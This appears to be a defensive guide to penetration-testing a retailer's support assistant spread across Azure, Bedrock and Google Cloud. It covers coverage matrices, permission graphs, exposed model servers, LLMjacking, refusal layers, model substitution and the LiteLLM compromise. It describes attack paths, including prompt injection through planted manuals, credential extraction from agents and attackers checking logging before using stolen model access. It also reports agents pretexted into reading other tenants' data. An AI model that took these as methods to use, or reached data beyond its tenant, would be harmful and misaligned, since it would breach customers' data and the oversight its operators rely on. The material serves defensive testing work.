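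Some companies are required to run penetration tests. The retailer takes card payments, so its contracts probably bind it to the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, requires internal and external penetration tests at least once every 12 months and after any significant change to infrastructure or applications. Application tests must cover at least the attack types listed in a separate requirement on secure software, which include injection into database queries and similar commands but don't explicitly include prompt injection. An assessor could argue that the requirement's phrase about other "injection-type flaws" covers it, but a tester who ignored the chat window could argue that it doesn't.

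The standard also limits its scope to systems that handle card data or could affect the security of that data. The refund tool presumably qualifies. The manuals on Google Cloud may also qualify, because a sentence in a manual can trigger the refund tool, but they look out of scope to anyone who doesn't know this.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under the regulation as adopted in 2022, all but the smallest firms must test the systems behind their critical functions at least yearly. At least every three years, larger firms that regulators select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. DORA lists types of test, from source-code reviews to penetration tests, but no attack class specific to language models. A threat-led test would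 include such attacks only if intelligence on likely attackers suggested them.

DORA could still be more helpful than PCI DSS to a firm on several clouds. If a threat-led test includes an outside technology provider, DORA requires the firm to take the measures needed to get that provider to participate. A bank with a loan assistant on Bedrock would therefore have a stronger reason than the retailer to press AWS for permission.

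Two other EU laws are relevant. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. As Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems*, the act covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, but this requirement does not oblige a company to commission a penetration test. A shop's support assistant would normally fall outside the high-risk category. A company under any of these rules should check the version in force when it sets the scope of its test.

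So an auditor can accept a penetration test in which no one sent the model an adversarial prompt. If the retailer wants the test to include adversarial prompts, it has to require them in the contract.

### The coverage matrix for the support assistant

Testing firms differ in what they cover. Kroll's *AI Security Testing Services* describes adversarial prompts, a cloud configuration review and a web application test, plus a questionnaire for the developers about parts the testers can't reach. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* describes a narrower service focused on how the model interacts with web applications and their APIs, with tests that range from poisoned data to forged requests. Both firms work from the OWASP list. Neither description mentions fallback models, so a buyer who has one would need to ask whether it would be tested.

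We can compare two scopes for testing the support assistant. The first is a standard web test with a cloud configuration review. The web testers attack the website and the refund tool's interface, and the reviewers check permissions and storage settings on all three clouds. The second scope adds model-specific tests: adversarial prompts to the Azure model, planted documents in the store and a check of the application's software packages. AWS hasn't answered the retailer's letter, so nobody sends adversarial prompts to Bedrock.

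The grid has seven components and thirteen attack classes. Ten of the classes are the OWASP entries, and the other three are ordinary software flaws, stolen keys or excess permissions, and misleading the person who approves large refunds. "Both" marks a cell tested in both scopes, "Second" a cell tested only in the larger scope, and "Neither" a cell that is relevant but untested. A dash marks an irrelevant cell.

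| Attack class | Website and code | Gateway | Azure model | Bedrock model | Document store | Refund tool | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaws | Both | Neither | – | – | – | Both | – |
| Stolen keys, excess permissions | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Prompt injection | – | – | Second | Neither | Second | Neither | – |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Both | – | Second | Neither | Both | Both | Both |
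| Excessive agency | – | – | Second | Neither | – | Second | – |
| Supply chain | Second | Neither | Neither | Neither | – | Neither | – |
| Data and model poisoning | – | – | – | – | Second | – | – |
| Unbounded consumption | Both | Neither | Second | Neither | – | Neither | – |
| Misinformation | – | – | Second | Neither | Neither | Neither | – |
| Hidden context exposure | – | – | Second | Neither | – | – | – |
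| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | – | – | – | Second | – | – |
| Improper output handling | Second | – | – | – | – | Neither | Neither |
| Misleading the human approver | – | – | – | – | – | Neither | – |

Another tester might well fill in some of these cells differently. Here, prompts typed into the chat window count as tests of the model that answers, not of the website. The logs have a cell for improper output handling because the 2026 entry covers terminal escape sequences, codes that can change what an engineer sees when reading a log on a text screen. The models' supply-chain cells will stay empty whatever the retailer pays, since the vendors won't let it inspect their weights. Those cells still belong in the grid because the risk exists even if the retailer can't check it.

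Coverage is then a simple fraction:

coverage = relevant cells tested ÷ all relevant cells

The grid has 45 relevant cells. The first scope covers 14 of them, or 31%. Half of those are in the row on keys and permissions, and counting them as tested is generous because a configuration review doesn't exploit anything. The second scope covers 26 cells, or 58%.

Test coverage varies widely between components. Under the second scope, tests cover seven of the eight relevant cells for the Azure model, but only one of eight for the Bedrock model, the permissions check. They cover four of ten for the refund tool, the only component that can pay out money.

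### Ten ticks and thirty-five empty cells

Suppose the retailer skips the web test and the configuration review and buys only a test "against the OWASP Top 10". The tester could try six entries on the Azure model (prompt injection, disclosure, excessive agency, consumption, misinformation and hidden context), two on the website and its code (supply chain and output handling), and two on the document store (poisoning and vector weaknesses). The report would then accurately show all ten entries as tested.

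That is ten cells out of 45, or 22%. The gateway, the Bedrock model, the refund tool and the logs would have no tests. Even if the retailer counted only the ten OWASP rows, it would have covered 10 of 34 relevant cells, or 29%. The ticks record which kinds of attack the tester tried but omit where, which is what a company on three clouds most needs to know.

Coverage figures can mislead too, and the easiest way to raise one is to redraw the grid. If the tester merged the Azure and Bedrock columns into one called "the model", the second scope would cover 25 of 37 cells, or 68%, without any more testing, and the report would no longer show the gap at Bedrock. Each provider's model therefore needs its own column, and the retailer and the tester should agree on the columns before the test, when neither knows which ones will look bad.

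The formula also treats all cells as equal and ignores depth. A single weak prompt fills the prompt-injection cell as fully as a week of adaptive attacks. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a related OWASP project, recommends setting minimum coverage criteria in advance, including which layers to test, how deeply and with how many inputs. It treats untested categories as findings to report. Testers could record the number of attempts in each cell instead of a tick, and set a higher minimum for the cells that matter most to the retailer.

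Access also affects what a cell can show. Respan advises sorting tests by the access they need, because anyone who can chat with an assistant can try some attacks, but testing for supply-chain tampering or poisoning requires seeing how the company builds the system and loads its data. If a tester with only a customer login finds no poisoned documents, the result is inconclusive, not a pass.

The retailer's testers would best spend another day on the refund tool. Several of its empty cells can be tested without the model, because a tester can send requests straight to the tool and see whether it enforces the refund limit. After that, the easiest way to improve coverage is to get a reply from AWS. With permission, the testers could repeat on Bedrock the six kinds of test they had already prepared for Azure, which would raise coverage to 32 of 45 cells, or 71%.

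## Testing the identities, storage and networks beneath the model

Testers can start on the cloud accounts before AWS replies, because this part of the test involves no adversarial prompts. They list what the retailer runs in each cloud, check what outsiders can reach, and work out what each key or service identity would let someone do.

### An inventory of AI services

The system diagram may leave out services the retailer's engineers have forgotten, so testers first list what the accounts contain. They go through every region in each cloud and record model endpoints, agents, retrieval indexes, notebooks, and rented GPU machines. They then compare the list with the bills, where a forgotten service may still appear.

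Attackers make the same list. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that Brucato and Clark's employer, the security vendor Sysdig, observed on November 28, 2025. Someone with a stolen AWS key listed the account's Bedrock agents, document collections, custom models and logging settings.

The inventory should also record which models each application uses. Brucato and Clark treat it as a warning sign when someone calls a model that is not otherwise used in the account. If the retailer's gateway calls only one Claude model on Bedrock, a call to an image generator is easy to spot.

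A list of AI services can miss a downloaded model that a developer runs on an ordinary rented virtual machine, because the account shows only the virtual machine.

### Model servers open to the internet

Developers often run downloaded models with Ollama, a free program that has no built-in login. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the standard command for its official Docker image (a ready-made package of the program) opens it to every network the machine is on. Unless a firewall blocks outside connections, anyone on the internet can then use the model and may be able to delete it.

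In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) describe an April 2025 search of FOFA, an index of internet-connected services. They searched for the typical page titles, headers and port numbers of 15 LLM deployment programs and found 320,102 services. For most of these programs, they then sent requests without a login to a sample of the servers. Of the Ollama servers, 309 of 384 answered (80%), compared with 10 of 362 (2.8%) for vLLM, a program built for heavier use, and 2 of 381 (0.5%) for Open WebUI, a chat page often put in front of Ollama.

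The low rates don't prove those servers were secure, since some may have exposed only a web page and no programming interface. But the gap is so large that the choice of program seems to matter a great deal. Over 40% of all the services used unencrypted HTTP.

In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked only Ollama. They probed the public IPv4 addresses every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and counted those where Ollama answered. The daily count rose from 10,473 to 16,059, and Ollama answered at 152,137 addresses over the year.

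Hou and colleagues counted 155,423 Ollama servers on April 20, 2025, but Xu and colleagues' highest daily count of the year, recorded five days later, was 16,821. FOFA may keep the addresses of servers that have gone offline, which would make the larger figure closer to a cumulative total. That would be consistent with SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which reports 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days of scanning, but not with the finding that 80% of sampled servers answered. The number open on any given day is therefore uncertain by a factor of about nine.

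SentinelLABS, part of the security vendor SentinelOne, also found that 48% of hosts advertised tool calling. The advertised capability may only describe what the installed model supports, so the figure doesn't show how many hosts had a working tool connected.

Many servers appear only briefly, which may be the most useful finding for a tester. In the year-long study, 26% of addresses answered on only one day, and half on five days or fewer. Cloud providers reassign addresses, so some of these may be one server that moved. Even so, a scan on the first morning of a ten-day test would miss a server that a developer starts on day four. Testers should repeat the scan daily and read the firewall rules in each account, which show what could be open even when nothing is running. When a server answers, its version and list of models are enough evidence. Xu and colleagues requested only these from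 Ollama and sent no prompts.

Owners rarely update these servers. For each of five known vulnerabilities, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses that ran an unpatched version. By the end of the study, at most 2.9% had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared, depending on the vulnerability. The share of all servers that were unpatched fell for four of the five, but mainly because new servers ran newer software. So a company that finds fewer old versions in this year's scan can't conclude that anyone is patching.

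### Storage for training and retrieval

The retailer stores its manuals in a bucket, a cloud storage area for files. Testers try to reach it with no login, with a login from an unrelated customer's account on the same cloud, and with each of the retailer's service identities. They include the unrelated account because some settings admit "any authenticated user", which can mean any customer of that cloud. For each attempt, the testers record whether they could list, read or change the files. Permission to change the manuals matters more than permission to read them, since any shopper can already download them.

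Tenable reported in 2025 that 14% of organizations using Bedrock had at least one AI training bucket without an explicit block on public access, and that 5% had at least one with overly broad permissions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. A bucket can be private without an explicit block, so the 14% had not necessarily exposed their data.

Testers also need to look for copies of the documents, because the retailer could lock the original bucket and still leave the same text open elsewhere. A search index holds much of the text of the documents it covers, and engineers may have copied the original files to a test account.

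### Secrets and API keys

The November 2025 intrusion began with working test keys that the attackers found in public buckets holding retrieval data. According to Brucato and Clark, the buckets had names typical of AI tools, and the attackers searched for such names.

Testers look for keys in code repositories, application settings, container images, notebooks, logs and retrieval documents. A key in a retrieval document is especially dangerous because the assistant could copy it into an answer to a customer. For each key that belongs to the retailer, the testers record which identity it logs in as, when it expires and whether it still works. They can check whether it works by making a call that returns only the name of the identity.

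### Permissions as a graph

Testers draw a graph of permissions because a list doesn't show how they combine. The nodes are identities and resources, such as a server, a service identity, a key or a bucket. Each edge is a permission that points from something an attacker might control to something that control would give access to. An attack path is a route through the graph from an outsider's starting point to an asset the retailer wants to protect.

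The November 2025 intrusion followed such a path. The stolen key belonged to a non-administrator who could read settings across much of the account, make limited use of Bedrock and change the code of Lambda functions. One of these functions ran under a role with administrator rights, so anyone who could change its code could use those rights. Eight minutes after stealing the first key, the attackers had a new key for an administrator. They used 19 identities in all.

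A reviewer who checked only which identities had administrator rights would have approved the first user. The graph therefore also needs edges for indirect control, such as when one identity can switch to another, create keys for it, change code that runs under it, or attach it to a new machine. Brucato and Clark advise companies to limit permission to change function code to the identities that deploy it, which would have blocked this path.

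### Roles and trust in three clouds

Testers have to translate between three permission systems to draw a single graph for the support assistant. Even the word "role" has different meanings. On AWS, a role is an identity that a program can take on for a limited time, while on Azure and Google Cloud it is a named set of permissions granted to an identity. So "anyone can assume this role" describes a serious flaw on AWS but makes little sense on Azure.

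| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity that a program uses | A role, or a user with a long-lived key | A managed identity or service principal in Microsoft's identity directory | A service account |
| How permissions are recorded | In policies on the identity and, for some services, on the resource | In an assignment that combines an identity, a role and a scope | In a policy on a resource that lists who has which role |
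| How far a grant extends | To whatever the policy names, including "everything" | To everything within the scope, such as a whole subscription | To everything beneath the resource, such as a whole project |
| How a program from another cloud gets in without a stored key | The role's trust policy accepts an outside identity provider | A credential setting on the identity names the outside issuer and program | An identity pool accepts the outside issuer, and a policy grants access |

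The last row describes federated trust, in which one cloud accepts another's signed statement of which program is calling and issues that program a short-lived credential. Testers check how narrowly each trust rule identifies the outside program, because a rule meant for the support assistant might accept every program in the retailer's Azure directory.

On AWS, testers also have to read both an agent's role and the policies attached to the agent. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, about its service for running agents, describes an execution role, which sets what an agent may do, and separate policies on the agent that control who may use it. A tester who reads only the roles would miss people given access through the agent's policies.

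### A path from Azure to Google Cloud

Suppose the assistant's code on Azure reads the manuals on Google Cloud with a long-lived key. Engineers have put that key in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets. The web server still has its outdated library. A path from the internet to the manuals then has five edges:

| From | To | Why the edge exists | Where the edge appears |
|---|---|---|---|
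| Outsider | Web server | The outdated library lets an outsider run code | Azure |
| Web server | Its managed identity | The server runs under that identity | Azure |
| Managed identity | Stored key | An engineer let the identity read every secret in the vault | Azure |
| Stored key | Google service account | The key logs in as that account | In neither cloud's settings |
| Google service account | Manuals | The account can change files as well as read them | Google Cloud |

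An Azure scanner would list a secret's name and perhaps its expiry date. It often lacks permission to read the secret's value, which grants no access to anything in Azure. A Google scanner would list the service account and show that someone had created a key for it, but Google has no record of where people keep copies of that key.

Running both scanners doesn't solve the problem. Call the Azure part of the graph *A* and the Google part *G*. One scanner looks for routes within *A*, the other looks for routes within *G*, and neither part contains a route from the web server to the manuals. The route exists only in the combined graph:

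*A* ∪ *G* ∪ {stored key → Google service account}

Testers can find the missing edge without logging in with the key. A Google key file includes its service account's name and a key ID, and an AWS access key also has an ID. Testers read the secrets the retailer has authorized them to read, then look up each ID in the other clouds' lists of keys. A scanner connected to all three clouds could do the same with permission to read secret values, but it would then hold every key the retailer owns.

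An earlier Sysdig report, *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), describes attackers with a script that checked stolen credentials against ten AI services, including Bedrock, Azure and Google's Vertex AI. It is unclear how often attackers get from one cloud into another this way. In the November 2025 intrusion, the attackers took over a user called AzureADRoleManager. The name suggests a connection to Azure, but Brucato and Clark describe the attackers' activity only inside AWS.

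With federated trust, the retailer would have no stored key to leak, but an intruder on the web server could still take the same route by obtaining a short-lived Google credential in the server's name. Google's settings would list the Azure identity, so a reviewer could trace the connection. A simpler fix is to give the service account read-only access to the manuals, since the assistant never needs to edit them.

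The coverage matrix has no cell for this path. In both scopes, every component is ticked in the row for stolen keys and excess permissions because reviewers had checked the settings in all three clouds. But nobody tested the connection between the website, where the path starts, and the document store, where it ends. Testers should therefore include with the matrix a list of the cross-cloud connections they tested.

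### Excessive default permissions in managed AI services

The provider creates some edges in the graph. When a customer starts a managed AI service, the provider may create an identity for the service, with permissions broad enough to suit many customers. The customer's engineers may never have looked at that identity.

For *Double Agents*, Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, deployed its own agent on Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google Cloud's service for running agents. The team had the agent reveal the credentials of the identity that Google had attached to it. By default, that identity could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. It could also download restricted program images from Google's own part of the service.

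Suppose someone at the retailer tries out a Vertex AI agent in the project that holds the manuals. If the agent runs under the default identity, anyone who takes over the agent can read every file in that project, even if the agent is unrelated to the support assistant.

Google revised its documentation after Unit 42's report and advised customers to give each agent its own service account with only the permissions it needs. It also changed the way developers deploy agents and told Unit 42 that the default identity could not alter production images. Unit 42 does not report that Google narrowed the identity's access to customers' buckets. Unit 42 ran the experiment on its own deployment, though the OECD AI incident monitor's entry on the case, *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), could suggest that attackers had used the flaw.

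In January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber had reported related problems in *Double Agent*. They found that someone with permission to update an agent could take over its default identity, then read other users' chats and the project's stored files. A second route was arguably worse because it began with a role meant only for viewing. If the project had a cluster for Ray, a program that spreads computing across machines, a viewer could get full control of the cluster's main machine. From there, the viewer could read and write the project's storage and BigQuery database. Google answered that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team, without promising a fix.

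In the AWS case, Unit 42 found that a tool for setting up agents on Bedrock AgentCore created a role with access to other agents across the account. An attacker who took over one agent could download the container images of the others, start them, and run code through any code interpreter in the account. The attacker could also read or alter another agent's memory if they knew its ID, and Unit 42 found such an ID inside a downloaded image.

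Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. AWS then added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing, and said customers should never use them in production. In June, Torkura (2026) wrote in *AgentCore or AgentSore* that the tool still came with the over-broad role. AWS also advertises "Instant Setup" as a benefit of creating roles automatically, which gives developers in a hurry a good reason to choose the option AWS warns against.

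The researchers do not report that the provider removed the excess permissions in any of these cases. The behavior is documented and the customer can change it, so both providers can treat it as the customer's part of shared responsibility. It belongs in a tester's report whether or not the provider calls it a flaw.

The retailer's testers don't need to repeat the experiments. Extracting a credential that Google manages could also take them into Google's systems. They can instead list the identity each agent runs under and read its permissions. A production agent that runs under the default identity is a finding on its own.

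### Logging and stolen model access

Thieves may want a company's cloud keys only for the models they open. Brucato calls this LLMjacking. In the 2024 case, attackers took cloud credentials from a system with an unpatched web framework and tried them on hosted models, apparently to resell access while the victim paid the bill. For Claude 2 on Bedrock, he calculated a worst case from the usage quota and the price at the time:

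500,000 tokens per minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 per day

Few thieves would reach every quota, and the prices are out of date. The retailer can put its own quotas and prices into the formula to decide whether those quotas are higher than it needs. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported a tenfold rise in the attackers' model requests in July 2024, though Sysdig sees only part of the activity and, because it sells detection tools, has an interest in reporting a rise.

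Testers check whether the logs would show such a theft. CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, records that someone called a Bedrock model, but not the prompt or the answer. Customers have to turn on invocation logging separately to keep those. In both Sysdig cases, the attackers checked this setting. In the November 2025 case, they found it off, then used nine models, including several from Anthropic.

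Logging may even deter some thieves. A program that appeared in the 2024 attack shares access to many accounts' models, and its developers say it won't use an AWS key with logging on. The retailer has to weigh this benefit against the risk of keeping customers' names and complaints in the logs.

The testers can then find out whether anyone reads the logs. With the retailer's agreement, they use a test key to send a harmless request to a model that the assistant never calls, in a region it never uses, and measure how long someone takes to respond. They repeat this in each cloud, because an alert on Azure doesn't cover Bedrock. A spending alert alone would come late. In 2024, the attackers first checked what each key could do without running a real query, which added almost nothing to the bill.

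Storage needs the same check. Google Cloud does not record who reads stored files unless the customer turns on that log. Without that log, the retailer could not tell whether an intruder had copied all of them.

### Model files and packages

Some model files can run code when they are loaded. These include files in pickle, a common Python format for saved objects, and Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources. Unit 42 found that Vertex AI stored a deployed agent's code as a pickle file. It warned that an attacker who altered the file might be able to run code inside the agent, but did not test this.

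Testers list each model or agent file that the retailer loads, with its source, format and cryptographic hash. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the publisher provides a hash, testers compare the two. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher released, so a harmful file from a careless or dishonest publisher would still pass. Formats such as safetensors, which store a model's weights without executable code, remove much of that risk.

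They also add the files to the permissions graph, because someone who can replace a file can control whatever loads it. Shparaga and Hasson didn't have to tamper with a stored file, because permission to update the agent was enough to replace its code. The retailer has files to check only for models that a developer has downloaded, not for those it rents on Azure and Bedrock.

The last check covers software packages, including the gateway's, since a compromised gateway could expose the keys for both model providers. Testers compare the running versions with lists of known vulnerabilities. They should read the version from the running program where they can, because a project's package list may only show what an engineer meant to install. Old versions can stay in use for a long time. The most common Ollama version in Xu and colleagues' study was 0.1.33, a 2024 release that lacks the fix for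 Probllama, a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the server remotely. Over the year, the share of servers without that fix rose from 7.9% to 9.3%.

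## Testing model endpoints and gateways when several providers serve them

If the retailer ran the same Claude model on both Azure and Bedrock, a test result from Azure would only suggest what might happen on Bedrock. The two deployments would have the same model name and probably the same weights, but they could differ in the filters around the model, the form in which the system prompt arrives, the region that processes the text and the logs that are kept.

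### What can differ under one model name

Even on Azure, one name can refer to two services. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, a guide to using Claude through Microsoft's model service, explains that customers can run some models on either Azure's infrastructure or Anthropic's. Customers choose in a menu labeled "Model version", and the default settings select Azure hosting when both options exist. Azure-hosted deployments reject requests that use code execution and several other features, so a test of code execution on an Anthropic-hosted deployment covers a feature that the Azure-hosted one lacks. Customers can also give a deployment any name, so a log entry for "support-assistant" may not identify the model.

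Foundry can restrict Claude's processing to the United States but not to Europe. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that flagged content could leave Azure for review by Anthropic even when Claude was hosted on Azure. According to Anthropic's guide, which lists newer models, flagged content is stored on Azure, and only data such as safety scores and billing records is stored elsewhere. The retailer's privacy staff would need to know which description applied on the day of the test.

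Filters also vary by provider and type of deployment. Microsoft applies default protections to Foundry's text models, including one against prompt injection by users. But for catalog models that customers pay for by the request, a Microsoft page lists four default categories (hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence) and does not mention prompt injection. On Bedrock, customers set up guardrails themselves. Trend Micro's *Best practice rules for Amazon Bedrock* includes checks that every agent refers to an existing guardrail and that the guardrail's prompt-attack filter is set to high. Testers should read the settings on each deployment rather than rely on the provider's general description.

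A gateway can alter the system prompt when it translates between APIs, since some take the prompt as a separate field and others take it as the first message in the conversation. Testers can check the translation by adding a harmless rule to the system prompt, such as ending every answer with the word "kettle", and sending the same question through each route. If the answers from one route don't follow the rule, the gateway may have dropped the system prompt or given it lower priority.

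For every call, testers record the model version, host, region, guardrail settings and the provider's request ID. Otherwise they may not be able to tell later which configuration produced a result.

### Which layer blocked the message

Some layers that can stop an attack protect only one route, so testers need a way to tell which layer stopped it. AWS lists three sources of refusals on Bedrock: the model's safety training, the vendor's usage policy and the platform's own protections. The retailer's guardrail is a fourth. A vendor can enforce its policy with classifiers, programs that sort messages into allowed and forbidden. Anthropic uses them on Claude Fable 5 but not on Claude Mythos 5.

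| Layer | What the tester is likely to see | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's guardrail | The retailer's own blocking message and an entry in the guardrail's log | Turn it off in a test deployment and resend the message |
| The cloud platform's filter | An error or filter label from Azure or AWS | Change the filter setting in a test deployment |
| The vendor's classifier | For Claude, the stop reason "refusal" and the name of a classifier | Read the category in the full response |
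| The model's training | An answer that declines, or a refusal with no classifier named | Send the message straight to the model, several times |

Testers need to keep the full response because the summary fields can mislead. Anthropic returns the same stop reason whether a classifier blocked a request to Claude or the model declined it, and only a second field identifies the classifier. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), relabels that stop reason "content_filter", according to AISI's *Fallbacks*. A tester could easily mistake this label for a result from Microsoft's content filter. Claude refusals also return a success status code, so a script that counts only errors as blocked attacks would record them as successful attacks.

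The cleanest method is to test the bare model first and then add one layer at a time, but testers can't always get access to the bare model. Microsoft lets only "managed customers" apply for full control over filtering in Azure OpenAI, and it wasn't accepting new managed customers when it published that rule. If the retailer isn't already a managed customer, its testers can change some filter settings but may never see how an OpenAI model on Azure behaves without a filter.

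One refusal also doesn't prove that a layer will block the same prompt every time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts gave highly unstable results across repeated runs on four small models.

### Evidence that endpoints with the same name behave differently

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) provided the first systematic evidence in *Model Equality Testing*. They took advantage of Meta publishing the weights of its Llama models, which lets anyone run a model and compare its answers with those from a company that sells access to it.

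A model gives different answers to the same prompt, so a single mismatch proves nothing. Gao and colleagues compared two collections of answers, *P* from the published weights and *Q* from the endpoint. Their measure of similarity, *k*, counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. The distance between the collections is:

distance = average *k* within *P* + average *k* within *Q* − 2 × average *k* between *P* and *Q*

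If the same model produced both collections, answers from different collections should be about as similar as answers from the same collection, and the distance between the collections should be close to zero. The researchers estimated how large a distance chance alone would produce and flagged an endpoint only if its distance was larger.

In simulations with 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, a version of the test that compared tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. The simulated differences included quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save money. In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 endpoints from nine companies, at less than $1 per audit. Three of the four Llama endpoints on Amazon Bedrock differed detectably from Meta's weights, while the same four models passed on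 Azure, the retailer's other cloud.

These results are more than two years old, and both providers may have changed their systems since. A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily less safe, because a small difference in how a provider picks words could be enough to get it flagged. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed.

Later work found larger discrepancies among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three services that resold access to well-known models without documenting where it came from. Eleven failed a test of the model's identity. Harmfulness scores were lower than the official model's on some endpoints and up to nearly twice as high on others. The study excluded Azure and other documented channels, so it doesn't show that large clouds substitute models, but it does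 give testers a reason not to try attacks on a cheap reseller first to save money.

Model substitution is harder to detect because honest providers configure the same model differently. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for this variation. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But the test needs a local copy of the claimed model, which rules out Claude and other models with unpublished weights.

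For those models, the retailer can compare an endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for prompts where two next words are almost equally likely. At the lowest randomness setting, a model may answer such a prompt with either word, and even a tiny change to the model can shift its answers toward one of them. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones, so daily checks are affordable. The paper cites an infrastructure fault at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its peak and went undetected for weeks.

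The retailer's testers could run this check on the first and last days of the test. They should hold the route constant, as *KBF* (2026) did by fixing the provider and disabling fallback. Otherwise they might blame the provider when the gateway has switched models. A stable result still wouldn't show that the filters had stayed the same, since ordinary prompts don't trigger them.

### Attacking the gateway itself

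Neither scope covers three of the gateway's relevant cells in the coverage matrix: ordinary software flaws, supply chain and unbounded consumption. Testing all three would raise the larger scope's coverage from 26 to 29 of 45 cells, or 64%, and testers can also do this before AWS replies.

Testers begin with authentication. They call the gateway with no key, an expired key, a revoked key and a key that should open only one model. They also try to reach its administration pages from the public internet. The code that checks keys can itself be vulnerable. In 2026, a flaw of this kind was disclosed in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. According to the *LiteLLM* entry in OSV, a public vulnerability database, the program inserted the caller's key directly into a database query. This let someone with no valid key read the gateway's database, possibly change it, and access the credentials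 the gateway manages. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) reports Sysdig's observation that exploitation attempts began about 36 hours after disclosure.

Next, testers find out where the gateway keeps its provider keys and who can read them. Any program running in the same environment can usually read long-lived keys stored in environment variables. Trend Micro recommends short-term keys for Bedrock. For Azure, Anthropic's guide describes using sign-in tokens, which typically expire after an hour, instead of a stored key.

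If several applications or client companies share the gateway, testers also check tenant separation: no tenant should be able to see another's data or spend its budget. They create two test tenants and put a unique phrase in one. From the other, they search for that phrase in logs, saved conversations and cached answers, and try to spend the first tenant's budget.

The code should enforce this separation, because models do so inconsistently. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) tested whether agents with tools could be induced to read another tenant's data. A tool interface that fixed the tenant in code rejected the request in all 56 trials that used a pretext. When the model made the decision, results varied by vendor, model generation and price tier. Claude models resisted well, older GPT and Gemini models did poorly, and GPT-5.6 models did much better than their predecessors. A retailer that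 relied on the model's refusal would have to repeat the test after every model change.

### The LiteLLM compromise

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies them as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, and PyPI also confirmed the attack. The malware searched for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and environment variables. It sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

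Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, without pinning its version. They believe a compromised copy of Trivy read LiteLLM's publishing passwords, which were stored in the same environment. The attackers then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to the registry.

Version 1.82.8 was worse because it included a file that ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. FutureSearch was the first to report the attack. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the package arrived as a dependency of a code editor plugin. The company noticed only because a bug in the malware crashed the machine.

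LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. The longer figure is more plausible. PyPI estimates about 1,700 normal installations a minute, which would make only 68,000 in 40 minutes, and many of those would have requested an older version. The number of victims is unknown because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day.

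If the retailer's gateway had installed either version, the attackers could have stolen the keys for Azure and Bedrock together, and the Google Cloud key if it was on the same machine. A network test of the gateway would probably have missed this, because the theft needed only an outgoing connection. Testers should search build records for the two versions as well as checking what is running now. Companies that used LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because that image specified an exact version of every package it installed.

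A gateway pinned to one version can miss later security fixes. The key-checking flaw that emerged a few weeks later affected every version from 1.81.16 up to, but not including, 1.83.7. These included 1.82.6, which LiteLLM had recommended as safe after the compromise, and 1.83.0, the first clean release that followed it. A company that took the advice in March and didn't update the gateway again was exposed in April. PyPI recommends waiting before installing new releases, perhaps for three days, with an exception for security fixes. Without that exception, three days could be too long when attackers start after 36 hours.

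### Fallback after a failure or a refusal

To test how the gateway handles failures and refusals from Azure without disrupting Azure, testers point the gateway's Azure route at their own dummy server in a test environment. The server lets one request time out, then returns an error, a rate-limit message and finally a normal-looking refusal. In each case, the testers record whether the gateway tries Bedrock and what it sends.

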